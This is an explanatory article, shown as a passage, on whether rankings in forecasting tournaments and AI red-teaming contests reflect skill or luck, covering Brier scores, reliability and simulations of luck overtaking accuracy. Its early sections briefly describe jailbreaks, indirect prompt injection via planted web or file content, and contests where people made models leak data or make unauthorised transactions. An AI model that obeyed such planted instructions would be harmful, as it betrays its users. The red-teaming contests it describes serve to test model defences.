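# Testing whether forecasting tournaments and AI red-teaming contests measure skill or luck

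## Skill, luck and what a contest score measures

In a forecasting tournament, many people state probabilities for the same future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. In an AI red-teaming contest, many people try to make AI models break their developers' rules, and judges count the successes. Both produce rankings, which organisers use to pay prizes and employers use to recruit top performers. Researchers have tested for over a decade how much of a forecasting ranking reflects ability, but hardly anyone has tested red-teaming rankings in the same way.

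*Skill*, or ability, is a lasting quality that makes a contestant do better on average over many comparable tasks. *Luck* is the part of a score that would not recur if the same contestant faced fresh tasks of the same kind. *Performance* is a contestant's score in one contest, and it mixes skill with luck. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, illustrate the difference with one-on-one basketball. If two players met again, the game would almost certainly end with a different score, although neither player's ability had changed. Luck also includes advantages that depend on which questions are asked. If half the questions concern a country where a forecaster once lived, and next season's questions are about somewhere else, the forecaster's advantage this season counts as luck.

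### The two kinds of contest

The modern forecasting tournament grew out of American intelligence research. In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched a programme in which several research groups each ran a tournament on the same questions, asking for forecasts from a few weeks to several months ahead. One of the groups, the Good Judgment Project, called its most accurate participants superforecasters. Smaller public tournaments now run all the time. Metaculus (2026), an online forecasting platform, offers $5,000 in a cup that runs from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027, with new questions every week. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* announces a contest of roughly 35 questions with $10,000 for the best forecasters, which AI programs can also win.

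According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the term "red-teaming" comes from Cold War military simulations in which red stood for the enemy. Computer-security specialists adopted it for staged attacks on buildings and networks, and AI developers borrowed it from them. Contestants usually attack a language model with text, either by looking for wording that gets past the model's restrictions (a "jailbreak") or by planting instructions in a web page or file that the model will read during a task (an "indirect prompt injection"). At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, thousands of attendees signed up to attack eight models.

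In the spring of 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran the *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, in which contestants tried to make anonymous models produce forbidden behaviours, such as leaking confidential data or making an unauthorised transaction. A *target* is one model paired with one forbidden behaviour, an *attempt* is one try by one contestant at one target, and a *break* is a success that the judges accept. A contestant could score only one break per target. A panel of AI judges ruled on each submission immediately, and contestants could appeal to human experts. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 breaks across 22 models and 44 behaviours, or about one break for every 29 attempts.

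Organisers run these contests mainly to learn about the models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a blog post from the US government's AI testing centre, presents them as a way to see how well defences work against attackers who adapt. In the contest that CAISI helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models and broke every model at least once. That finding holds whether or not the best attacker was lucky. The ranking of contestants is a by-product, but it helps decide who gets job opportunities, and these go to the wrong people if a high rank is mostly luck. Gray Swan offered its top ten contestants fast-tracked job interviews at the company and at the UK institute. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company's new platform opened with a $300,000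 competition and gives top performers a route into professional testing work.

### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 60% can't be marked right or wrong the way an attempted break can, so forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a meteorological journal in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for one who is completely confident in the wrong answer every time.

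Suppose three people forecast whether a football team will win its next match.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Score if the team wins | Score if it does not | Average score if the true probability is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Ben | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Carl | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

The *true probability* is the chance that an ideal forecaster would give the event. Theorists assume it, but nobody observes it. If it is 60% here, Ben is the best forecaster of the three, but he cannot win on this match, because Ana beats him if the team wins and Carl beats him if it does not. Ben has the best score only when scores accumulate over many matches.

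A little algebra explains the last column. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the same for everyone, because even an ideal forecaster cannot know how an uncertain event will turn out. The second term comes from the forecaster's own error and is zero only when *q* equals *p*. This makes the scoring rule *proper*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. Skill is hard to see in the score because a forecaster's error can add little to it. For an event with a true probability of 50%, the first term is 0.25, while an error of ten percentage points adds only 0.01.

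The Brier score is one of infinitely many proper scoring rules for yes-or-no questions (MacKay, 2025, *Who has the best probabilities?*). Another is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who gave that outcome a probability of zero gets an infinitely bad score.

A proper scoring rule does not guarantee honest forecasts when there is a prize for coming first. MacKay describes this problem in the World Cup tournaments of the mathematics department at York. If only the winner gets a prize, players in second or third place do better near the end to abandon their real probabilities and gamble on extreme ones, while the leader has reason to be cautious. When MacKay led with a few games to go, he switched to cautious probabilities. These turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers', which his closest rival had been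 submitting all along, so the rival could not overtake him. MacKay's remedy is to collect all the forecasts in advance. Where players can see the standings and keep forecasting, the final order partly depends on who gambled and whether the gamble succeeded.

### Ability plus error

Psychologists who design examinations have long had a simple model for scores of this kind, which Himmelstein and colleagues apply to forecasting:

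observed score = true score + error.

The true score represents the contestant's lasting ability on the contest's scale, and the error is everything else that affects the observed score. If the errors are random and average zero, the observed score is an unbiased estimate of ability, meaning that overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average.

Himmelstein and colleagues warn that this condition often fails. In many tournaments people choose which questions to answer, and someone who picks easy ones gets a better score without being a better forecaster. Forecasting later also helps, because a question gets easier as its closing date approaches and news comes in. Unless everyone answers the same questions at the same time, or the analyst corrects for the differences, the "error" includes a steady advantage for some contestants that averaging will not remove. Red-teamers likewise choose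 which targets to attack and how many hours to spend on them.

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between contestants. It ranges from 0, when everyone has the same ability, to 1, when luck plays no part. Researchers can't observe true scores, so they estimate reliability by scoring the same people on two separate sets of tasks and correlating the results. Luck on one set should be unrelated to luck on the other, so any correlation should come from lasting differences.

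A reliable score may measure something other than the intended ability. Gray Swan's contest ran for a month and rewarded the total number of breaks, so a contestant with free evenings could well finish high every time. A break count could therefore be quite reliable and still be a poor measure of who would find the most breaks in a fixed number of hours.

Reliability also depends on who enters. *Luck and Skill in Tournament Golf* (2018) begins with the first round of the 2005 US Open, in which 156 of the world's best male golfers, all presumably trying their hardest, had widely varying scores. Such players differ far less in ability than golfers in general, so luck accounts for more of the difference in their scores. For the same reason, a reliability figure from a contest open to everybody does not apply to a final among experts.

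The same model implies *regression to the mean*, which means that people picked for extreme scores tend to score nearer the average next time. A very high score usually requires both ability and good luck, and only the ability carries over to the next contest. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of students with extremely high midterm marks, who will on average do less well in the final exam although they are no less able. The lower the reliability, the larger the expected drop. If reliability is 0.25 and a contestant finished 20 points above average, the best guess for the next comparable contest is 5 points above average.

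Francis Galton discovered regression to the mean in the nineteenth century, when he found that the children of tall parents are on average shorter than their parents. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* points out that without a comparison group, one can easily mistake it for the effect of a programme. For example, a training course for a season's worst forecasters would appear to work even if it taught them nothing.

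### What a winner proves

If 1,024 people each call ten coin tosses, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. On average one person will have a perfect record, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. Anyone with a perfect record will on average get only five of the next ten tosses right, though they would seem extraordinary to someone who saw only their first ten calls. First-round scores don't predict second-round scores, so reliability is zero and regression to the mean is complete.

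If ten people who can call a toss correctly 70% of the time join the crowd, each has about a 2.8% chance of a perfect record. Together they will produce about 0.28 perfect records on average, compared with one from the guessers. A person with a perfect record therefore has only about a 22% chance of being skilled. That is far higher than the 1% chance for someone picked at random from the crowd, so the record is evidence of skill, but it is much weaker evidence than it looks because so many unskilled people had a chance to produce it.

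Winning margins in real contests can also be too small to identify the best forecaster. MacKay won the 2010 York tournament by 0.002 on a three-outcome version of the Brier score. His winning score was 0.298, and giving equal chances to a win, a draw and a loss would have scored 0.333. By his rule of thumb, a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 for us to be almost certain that they are also the best forecaster, and he concludes that he probably got lucky. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI programs by 0.26 points per question, on a different scale from the Brier score, with a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 times in 100.

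Arguments about skill in contests tend to run together three questions that need different evidence.

Any reliability above zero shows that skill affects a contest's results at least a little, provided that the lasting differences between contestants' scores come from ability and not from spare time or a choice of easy questions. With enough contestants and tasks, a researcher can detect even a very small effect of skill.

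American disputes over the legality of fantasy sports, in which players assemble imaginary teams and win money based on how the real athletes perform, typically depend on how much of the outcome is due to skill. Showing that skill plays some part would not settle such a case, because nearly every game that people play for money involves some skill. *Luck and the Law* (Getty, Li and colleagues, 2018) used data from the fantasy-sports site FanDuel to address this question of how much skill matters.

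How likely a particular winner is to be skilled depends on the winner's margin, the number of rivals and the winner's past record. In the coin-tossing example with ten gifted callers, skill affects the results, but the champion is still most likely to be a lucky guesser. The York tournament was a less extreme case. MacKay estimates that he could rank each of the top 15 to 20 forecasters only to within three to five places either way, which is enough to tell the leaders from the bottom of that list but not to identify the best forecaster.

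Scoring rules can make it even harder to tell skill from luck in a red-teaming contest. Gray Swan's top five contestants in 2025 tied at 924 breaks, out of at most 968 targets if every behaviour was open on every model. They had nearly run out of targets, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. GSMA, the mobile-phone industry's association, breaks ties in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* first by the share of a contestant's submissions that succeed. Under that rule, the same five people might have finished in a different order with the same skill and luck.

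Researchers have used five designs to study the three questions. Sample-size calculations estimate how many questions it takes before the better of two forecasters will probably have the better score. Simulations, such as those in David Aldous's *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), invent forecasters of known accuracy and count how often the most accurate one wins. Studies of repeat performance check whether people who did well on one set of questions do well on the next. Item response models estimate each person's ability together with each question's difficulty and how well it separates strong forecasters from weak ones, which allows a fairer comparison of people who answered different questions. In the fifth design, researchers label a group as skilled before the contest and then compare its results with everyone else's.

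## How many questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart

Sample-size calculations start from the expected Brier score of a forecast *q*, which is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* derives it from the two scores that are possible. With probability *p* the event happens and the forecaster scores (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not happen and the score is q². The expected score is therefore

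p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Multiplying out the brackets gives p − 2pq + pq² + q² − pq². The two pq² terms cancel, which leaves p − 2pq + q². Subtracting p² and adding it back changes nothing, but the terms then fall into two groups:

(p − p²) + (p² − 2pq + q²) = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

MacKay calls (q − p)², the part that reflects skill, the penalty.

An actual score also contains luck, because the event either happens or doesn't. If *X* is 1 when it happens and 0 when it does not, the score on a single question is

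p(1 − p) + (q − p)² + (1 − 2q)(X − p).

The last term averages zero, but its size grows as the forecast moves away from 50%, so luck affects bolder forecasters' scores more on each question. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25 and is unaffected by luck.

### A perfect forecaster against one who is ten points off

MacKay's example uses events that all have a true probability of 50%. One forecaster always says 50%, and the other is always ten points off, for example at 60%. The first scores 0.25 on every question. The second scores 0.16 if the event happens, which is 0.09 better, and 0.36 if it does not, which is 0.11 worse. On average the second forecaster does 0.01 worse per question. The gap typically strays from that average by 0.10 (its standard deviation), so luck on a single question is ten times as large as the difference in skill.

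Luck averages out slowly, because the standard deviation of an average over N independent questions is proportional to 1/√N. After 100 questions, the standard deviation is 0.01, the same size as the penalty, and the worse forecaster still has about a 16% chance of finishing ahead. After 400 questions, it is 0.005, and the chance is about 2%.

Counting outcomes gives nearly the same answer. Over 100 questions, the forecaster who always says 60% wins if at least 56 of the events happen, which has a probability of 13.6%. Exactly 55 produces a tie, which has a probability of 4.8%. MacKay's 16% comes from a bell-curve approximation that in effect counts half the ties as wins. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* puts the chance at around 15% for a contestant who switches at random between 40% and 60%.

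The same reasoning works for an error of any size *d* on events with a true probability of 50%. The penalty is d² per question and the standard deviation is *d*, or d/√N for the average over N questions. The penalty equals two standard deviations when d² = 2d/√N, which gives

N = (2/d)².

With that many questions, the better forecaster will be ahead about 98% of the time. But someone who sees only the scores needs more questions, because they don't know who is better or whether there is any difference. By convention, they would want an observed gap of at least about two standard deviations, which equally good forecasters would produce in only about 5% of contests. If the expected gap is exactly two standard deviations, luck will push the observed gap below that about half the time, so the test has a statistical power of only about 50%.

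*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for how many questions a test needs to reach a chosen power. It was written for tests of AI models but applies to any comparison on a shared set of questions. For 80% power and the same 5% rate of false alarms, the expected gap has to be 2.8 standard errors, so the number of questions needed becomes (2.8/d)².

| Error when the true probability is 50% | Average penalty | Questions for the better forecaster to be ahead 98% of the time | Questions for 80% power |
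|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.04 | 100 | about 200 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 400 | about 785 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 1,600 | about 3,140 |
| 2 points | 0.0004 | 10,000 | about 19,600 |

Halving a forecaster's error quadruples the number of questions needed to tell the two forecasters apart. In a contest of 35 questions, such as the one Astral Codex Ten plans for 2027, the expected gap between their scores reaches two standard deviations only if the error is at least about 34 percentage points.

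Telling a perfect forecaster from an imperfect one takes the most questions when the events have a true probability of 50%. For events with another true probability p, that number is multiplied by 4p(1 − p). At 90% the multiplier is 0.36, so detecting a ten-point error takes 144 questions instead of the 400 needed at 50%.

An exact calculation about American presidential elections agrees well with this formula. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) imagined a series of elections in which the favourite always has an 89% chance. They calculated that it would take 647 elections, or 2,588 years, before a forecaster who always says 89% has a 95% chance of a better record than one who always says 85%. The formula, adjusted to a 95% chance, gives about 660 elections. Against a rival who always says 50%,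 both the calculation and the formula give seven.

### When nobody knows the true probabilities

Real contestants are all imperfect, and nobody can look up the true probabilities to see by how much. MacKay therefore compares two forecasters directly. If one states *q* and the other *r*, the difference between their scores on a question is

(X − q)² − (X − r)² = (q − r)(q + r − 2X).

Its expected value is (q − p)² − (r − p)², the difference between their two penalties. The p(1 − p) part has cancelled. The standard deviation of the difference is 2|q − r|√(p(1 − p)), and since √(p(1 − p)) is never more than one half, the standard deviation is never more than |q − r|. Over N independent questions, the difference between the two average scores therefore has a standard deviation of at most

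δ/√N,

where δ is the root-mean-square gap between the forecasts: square the gap on each question, average the squares and take the square root. Anyone with a record of the forecasts can work this out without knowing a single true probability. The bound is also fairly tight, because the real standard deviation is more than 90% of it whenever the true probabilities lie between 30% and 70%.

For two forecasters who typically differ by ten points, the bound after 100 questions is 0.01, so a lead of more than 0.02 would be hard to explain by luck. MacKay's rule of thumb for winning margins comes from this calculation.

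It can be hard to tell which of two people forecasts better even when their forecasts are far apart. Suppose that on events with a true probability of 50%, one person always says 70% and another 60%. Their penalties, the squared distances from the true probability, are 0.04 and 0.01, and the expected difference of 0.03 reaches two standard deviations after about 45 questions. If instead one says 60% and the other 42%, their forecasts are further apart, but they are almost equally wrong. Their penalties are 0.01 and 0.0064, and the difference would take 10,000 questions to reach two standard deviations.

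MacKay won the 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament, which had 64 matches, by 0.002. If his probabilities typically differed from the runner-up's by ten percentage points, the standard deviation of the difference in their scores would be about 0.1/√64, or 0.0125, since the three-outcome score behaves much like the two-outcome one. His lead was less than a sixth of that. Two equally good forecasters would finish at least that far apart in about 87% of such tournaments. If 0.002 were the true difference between them, it would take 10,000 matches, or about 156 World Cups, for the difference to reach two standard deviations.

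If their forecasts typically differed by only five points, 2,500 matches would be enough to tell them apart. But the matches at the end, after MacKay switched to almost the same bookmakers' probabilities as his rival, provided hardly any evidence about who was better, because nearly identical forecasts get nearly identical scores.

Even MacKay's lead over a very simple method is not conclusive. Someone who forecast every match using the historical frequencies of wins, draws and losses would have scored 0.327, against his 0.298. If his forecasts typically differed from those frequencies by 15 points, his lead was only about one and a half standard deviations.

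These calculations apply to two people chosen before anyone has seen the scores. In a field of hundreds, there are many more chances for someone to take the lead by luck.

### The formal test

*Evaluating probability forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) justifies this comparison without requiring the questions to be independent. The simplest theory of averages does require independence, but forecasters learn from earlier outcomes, and earlier events affect later ones. Lai and colleagues assume only that each event has some true probability given everything that has happened before it. Each new question then adds a random error that averages zero whatever came earlier. Mathematicians call a running total of such errors a martingale, and under mild conditions it follows a bell curve in the long run, just as a sum of independent errors does.

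This justifies a 95% confidence interval equal to the observed difference in average scores plus or minus 1.96 × δ/√N. The interval is cautious because it uses the largest possible value of p(1 − p), one quarter. The interval estimates how much closer, in squared error, one person's forecasts were to the true probabilities than the other's, though the scores can't be used to calculate either person's distance from those probabilities.

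Lai and colleagues tried the method on rain forecasts that the US National Weather Service issued for Queens, New York, between June 2007 and March 2009, about 660 days. Forecasts made one day ahead had a Brier score of 0.125. Forecasts made two days ahead were worse by 0.021, give or take 0.010, so the extra day clearly mattered. The difference between forecasts made four and five days ahead was 0.010, give or take 0.011, which could be chance. Nearly two years of daily questions were therefore barely enough to detect a difference of 0.01, the penalty for a forecast probability that is ten percentage points off.

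The interval can be narrower if the events fall into groups with equal probabilities, such as loans that a bank puts in the same risk class. The share of loans in a class that default then gives an estimate of p(1 − p) to use in place of one quarter. For events with a 10% chance, this makes the interval 40% shorter. If the probabilities within a group are not equal, the estimate tends to be too large, which makes the interval too wide rather than too narrow. Questions in a geopolitical tournament rarely fall into such groups.

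A more serious limitation for measuring skill is that the interval accounts for luck in how the events turned out, but not for luck in which questions the organisers asked. If half the questions are about a country where one forecaster used to live, that forecaster may really have been closer to the true probabilities, but the test can't show that this advantage would carry over to other questions.

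Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set that the organisers could have asked. He calculates the standard error from how much the score difference varies between questions, so it covers both kinds of luck. It can be larger than δ/√N, and it is more appropriate for a claim about lasting ability, provided the questions resemble a random sample.

### Comparing scores question by question

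Both methods calculate the difference in scores on each question, then average those differences. Comparing two overall averages as if they were unrelated would lose most of the information, because some questions produce bad scores for nearly everyone. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), which tested seven AI models, the question accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores and the model for only 0.5%. That gap is very large, although seven models are too few to estimate the second figure precisely.

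If one forecaster always says 90% and another always says 80% about events with a true probability of 90%, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.64 when an event fails to happen, and 0.01 and 0.04 when it happens. Because the two scores rise and fall together, the difference between them varies much less than either score does. If both forecasters answer the same questions, 144 are enough for the expected gap between their average scores to reach two standard deviations. If they answer separate sets of questions of the same kind, each of them needs 3,600.

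This shared luck is why *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* calls a valid test "quite complicated". A test can account for it by using the difference between the two forecasters' scores on each question. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, does this by resampling. It lists the differences and subtracts their average from each, so that the new list averages zero, as expected if the two forecasters were equally good. It then draws 10,000 new lists at random from this one and checks how often chance produces an average as large as the original. This method can detect a forecaster who is slightly better on every question, which separate confidence intervals for the two scores would probably miss.

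Pairing also prevents unfair comparisons between people who answered different mixes of questions. Someone who always forecasts the long-run frequency of rain scores 0.25 where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten. MacKay concludes that scores from tournaments whose events happened at different rates can't be compared fairly.

Some questions affect the average score much more than others, even when forecasters answer the same set. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 50 questions with a 50% chance and 50 with a 5% chance. A forecaster who states those base rates scores about 0.149. One who foresees every rare event perfectly, and still says 50% to the rest, scores 0.125. Another could get the same score by saying 5% for every rare event and improving from 0.25 to about 0.20 on the 50% questions. A paired test can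 show that one forecaster has the better average, but that average is weak evidence of who is better at foreseeing rare events.

### Related questions

Pairing does not help when several questions depend on the same event. A tournament might include ten questions about one war, such as whether there will be a ceasefire by June, whether the two presidents will meet, and whether a border crossing will reopen. If one forecaster is ten percentage points more hopeful than another on all ten, a single peace deal could give that person the better score on every question, and its collapse could do the reverse. The ten results would mostly reflect luck on one event.

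Grimmer and colleagues give a formula for this in the case of election forecasts, which simplifies to an effective number of questions. If N questions come in equal groups of *m*, and the results on any two questions in the same group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With 100 questions in ten groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 27. Adding more questions on the same ten subjects hardly helps, because at that correlation no subject can ever be worth more than about 3.3 independent questions. New subjects help much more.

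State results in a presidential election are an extreme case, since an error in the national polls affects many states at once. Grimmer and colleagues took the 2020 model of FiveThirtyEight, an election-forecasting site, as the truth and used it to simulate thousands of years of elections. They counted how many elections it took for the model's state forecasts to have a reliably better Brier score than each of four rivals. It took 14 elections, or 56 years, to beat FiveThirtyEight's outdated 2016 forecast, and 22 elections, or 88 years, to beat the betting market PredictIt. Those 22 elections would have produced more than 1,100 state results. For forecasts of the total electoral vote, judged by their average absolute error, the numbers ranged from 39 elections to more than 1,000. The simulation assumes that politics never changes, so the real waits would be longer. It also assumes that the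 2020 model is right, so it can't show which of these forecasts is best in reality.

Miller's remedy is to treat each group of related questions as a unit. The analyst subtracts the overall average score difference from the difference on each question, then adds up the results within each group. The analyst then squares each group's total, adds the squares, takes the square root of the sum, and divides it by the number of questions to get the standard error. If results within a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the totals are large and so is the standard error.

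The correction can be large. Miller applied it to the scores of Anthropic's AI models on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error, so the test was only as informative as about 1,000 independent questions. On another test, with the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

Lai and colleagues instead allow for dependence by letting events be related through their true probabilities, so that a peace deal would raise the true probability of everything that follows from it. This keeps their interval valid, but the forecaster who happened to be hopeful gets credit for having been closer to the truth on all ten questions. That accurately describes the contest, but it counts one lucky guess ten times when used to judge lasting ability.

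The bell curve is only an approximation, and it may be a poor one for small tournaments. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred data points. In the paper's simulations of tests with grouped questions, only one of the methods tried gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size. That method was a Bayesian model (one that starts from explicit assumptions and updates them with the data) that accounted for the groups. A tournament with 100 questions on ten subjects has only ten groups, so even a corrected standard error is a rough estimate.

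The analyst also has to decide which questions to group together. Ten questions about one war clearly belong together, but an American election can also affect trade policy, oil prices and a war on another continent. An analyst who groups questions by topic will miss links like these and will probably still overestimate how much evidence the contest provides.

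## Why the winner of a large tournament is often not the best forecaster

A tournament's winner is the forecaster with the highest total of skill and luck, and the luckiest member of a field tends to be luckier when the field is larger. If luck follows a bell curve, the luckiest of ten people is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the luckiest of 300 is about 2.9 above it. In a field of 300 equally good forecasters, an average of about seven will finish at least two standard deviations ahead of any given rival by luck.

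The same thing happens whenever someone picks the best-looking of many candidates. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2020) models a buyer who appraises many items, each with a random error, and takes the one that looks most valuable. When the errors are small, the buyer's average loss grows with the square of the typical error. When they are larger, the loss grows in proportion to the error, because the model has far more mediocre items than excellent ones and some of the mediocre ones are appraised too high.

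The best forecaster in a tournament may have almost no chance of winning, whereas a buyer choosing among several items is at least more likely to pick the best one than any other single item.

### Three hundred simulated forecasters

In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, David Aldous simulated tournaments with 100 questions, ten at each of the true probabilities 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, ..., 0.95. Every contestant forecast every question once. Each contestant had a fixed error, which the simulation randomly added to or subtracted from the true probability, setting results below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. For example, a contestant with an error of 0.10 would forecast 0.45 or 0.65 when the true probability was 0.55. Aldous added up the Brier scores instead of averaging them, so someone who knew every true probability would score 16.75 on average.

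In a contest between two people, the more accurate forecaster usually wins. The table shows how often.

| Error of the more accurate forecaster | Rival's error 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 87% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | | 77% | 92% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.10 | | | 78% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| 0.15 | | | | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.20 | | | | | 76% | 91% |
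| 0.25 | | | | | | 73% |

The sample-size formulas give much the same answers. A forecaster with an error of 0.05 has a total penalty of 0.25 over the 100 questions, and the difference between that forecaster's score and a perfect forecaster's has a standard deviation of about 0.41. The perfect forecaster should therefore win 73% of the time, as in the simulation.

Aldous then entered 300 contestants at once, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 0.3. The most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate contestant, with an error of about 0.10, and the most accurate contestants never won. Neighbours in the ranking differed by only 0.001, which would explain why the single most accurate contestant did not win often, but not why the most likely winner ranked so far from the top.

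### How luck overtakes accuracy

Aldous explains the result with a simpler tournament, in which all 100 events have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and scores exactly 25. Another contestant says 30% or 70% at random, receives a penalty of 0.09 or 0.49 on each question, and averages a total of 29. Aldous gives the standard deviation of this total as 1.83, but it is exactly 2.

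To score below 25, this contestant has to lean the right way on at least 61 of the 100 questions, and the probability of that is about 1.8%. If 100 people forecast like this, each choosing sides independently, there is about an 83% chance that at least one of them beats the perfect forecaster.

The same calculation works for any error σ. The contestant's total averages 25 + 100σ², and its standard deviation is 10σ. Aldous expects a winning score of around 23 in a field of 300, and to get there the contestant has to be lucky by

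(2 + 100σ²) / 10σ

standard deviations.

| Error | Average total | Standard deviation | Luck needed to score 23, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25.04 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| 0.05 | 25.25 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.10 | 26 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.14 | 26.96 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.20 | 29 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.30 | 34 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

Very accurate contestants can hardly get lucky, because their forecasts are close to 50% and such forecasts always score close to 25. Luck affects the scores of very inaccurate contestants much more, but not enough to make up for the penalty for their errors. The winner therefore tends to come from in between. Aldous says he would not be surprised if the winner were the 100th or 200th best forecaster. Those two have errors of 0.10 and 0.20, and they need the same amount of luck to win.

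When the true probabilities vary, even a perfect forecaster's score depends partly on how events turn out. The most accurate contestants all give nearly the same forecasts, so their scores rise and fall together, and as a group they have roughly as many chances of a lucky score as one person. Less accurate contestants' forecasts differ more from each other, so they have many separate chances.

The table also shows why the result depends on how good the best contestants are. Once the error is above about 0.14, more error only makes a score of 23 harder to reach. Aldous raised the range of errors first to 0.05–0.35, then to 0.10–0.40, and then to 0.15–0.45. The more accurate contestants soon became more likely to win, as expected, but winners still came from further down the ranking than one might guess. The top ten finishers showed a similar pattern. The paradox was even stronger when he drew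 each contestant's errors from a continuous range instead of two fixed values.

Aldous tentatively concludes that winning is strong evidence of superior ability only if the better forecasters are not reliably close to the true probabilities. Nobody observes the true probabilities, so an organiser can't check directly whether this condition holds.

Even when the paradox is strongest, the winner is usually a good forecaster, well above average though probably not one of the best. An error of 0.10 adds a penalty of 0.01 per question, while the average penalty across the field of 300 is 0.03.

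Aldous contrasts forecasting with sports like basketball, where players score points directly by skill. A bad shot rarely helps the player who takes it, but saying 60% when the true probability is 50% earns a forecaster a better score about half the time than saying 50% would have.

### When contestants share their errors

The simulation assumes that contestants' errors are independent. Aldous calls this a serious weakness, because real contestants read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

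Shared errors should make the paradox weaker. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50% and a perfect forecaster faces 299 rivals who are all ten points off. If the rivals' errors are independent, at least one rival is almost certain to beat the perfect forecaster. If the rivals all make identical forecasts, they all get the same score, which has about a 14% chance of beating the perfect forecaster's. Real tournaments fall between these extremes, so the best forecaster should win more often than in the simulation.

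Aldous considers a version where all contestants overestimate every probability. The most accurate contestant then has a relatively high chance of winning, because all the others score worse when fewer events happen than expected. He also simulated a field in which half the contestants overestimate and half underestimate, with errors again starting from zero. One of the most accurate contestants will probably win if about as many events happen as the true probabilities imply, but otherwise some of the biased contestants get lucky.

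The simulation also assumes that a contestant's errors are independent from one question to the next. If errors on related questions, such as several about one war, all lean the same way, the tournament in effect has fewer questions, and a lucky winner is more likely than in the simulation.

### Prizes that reward extreme forecasts

Aldous's contestants make mistakes, but they never try to game the scoring. A prize for the winner gives forecasters a reason to do so. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, so she thinks she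 has an 80% chance.

Collecting all the forecasts in advance, as MacKay recommends, would not remove this incentive. Contestants could no longer react to the standings, but they could still act on a good guess about their rivals' forecasts. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on the data-science platform Kaggle. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

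Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, measured the advantage by simulation. One of their tournaments has ten yes-or-no questions and 35 contestants of four kinds:

- ten skilled forecasters who report honestly
- ten equally skilled forecasters who make all their forecasts somewhat more extreme
- five equally skilled forecasters who take the question closest to 50% and move it at random to 0% or 100%
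- ten unskilled forecasters, whose errors can be four times as large on the simulation's logarithmic scale

Over 10,000 runs, the five who gambled on a single question did best. The unskilled forecasters came next, then those who exaggerated everything, and the honest skilled forecasters came last.

In another simulation, contestants forecast a number instead of a yes-or-no event, and one of them knows the true distribution of every answer. With five questions and 30 rivals, this perfect forecaster finishes in the top three only 13.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% if the ranking were random. Distorting one forecast can raise the chance to 16.2%, and distorting two can raise it to 17.3%. Chance probably inflates these last two figures slightly, because Sempere and Lawsen tried many distortions, with 5,000 runs for each, and kept the best. With around ten questions, the incentive to distort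 any one forecast is much smaller.

### Paying for honesty with a lottery

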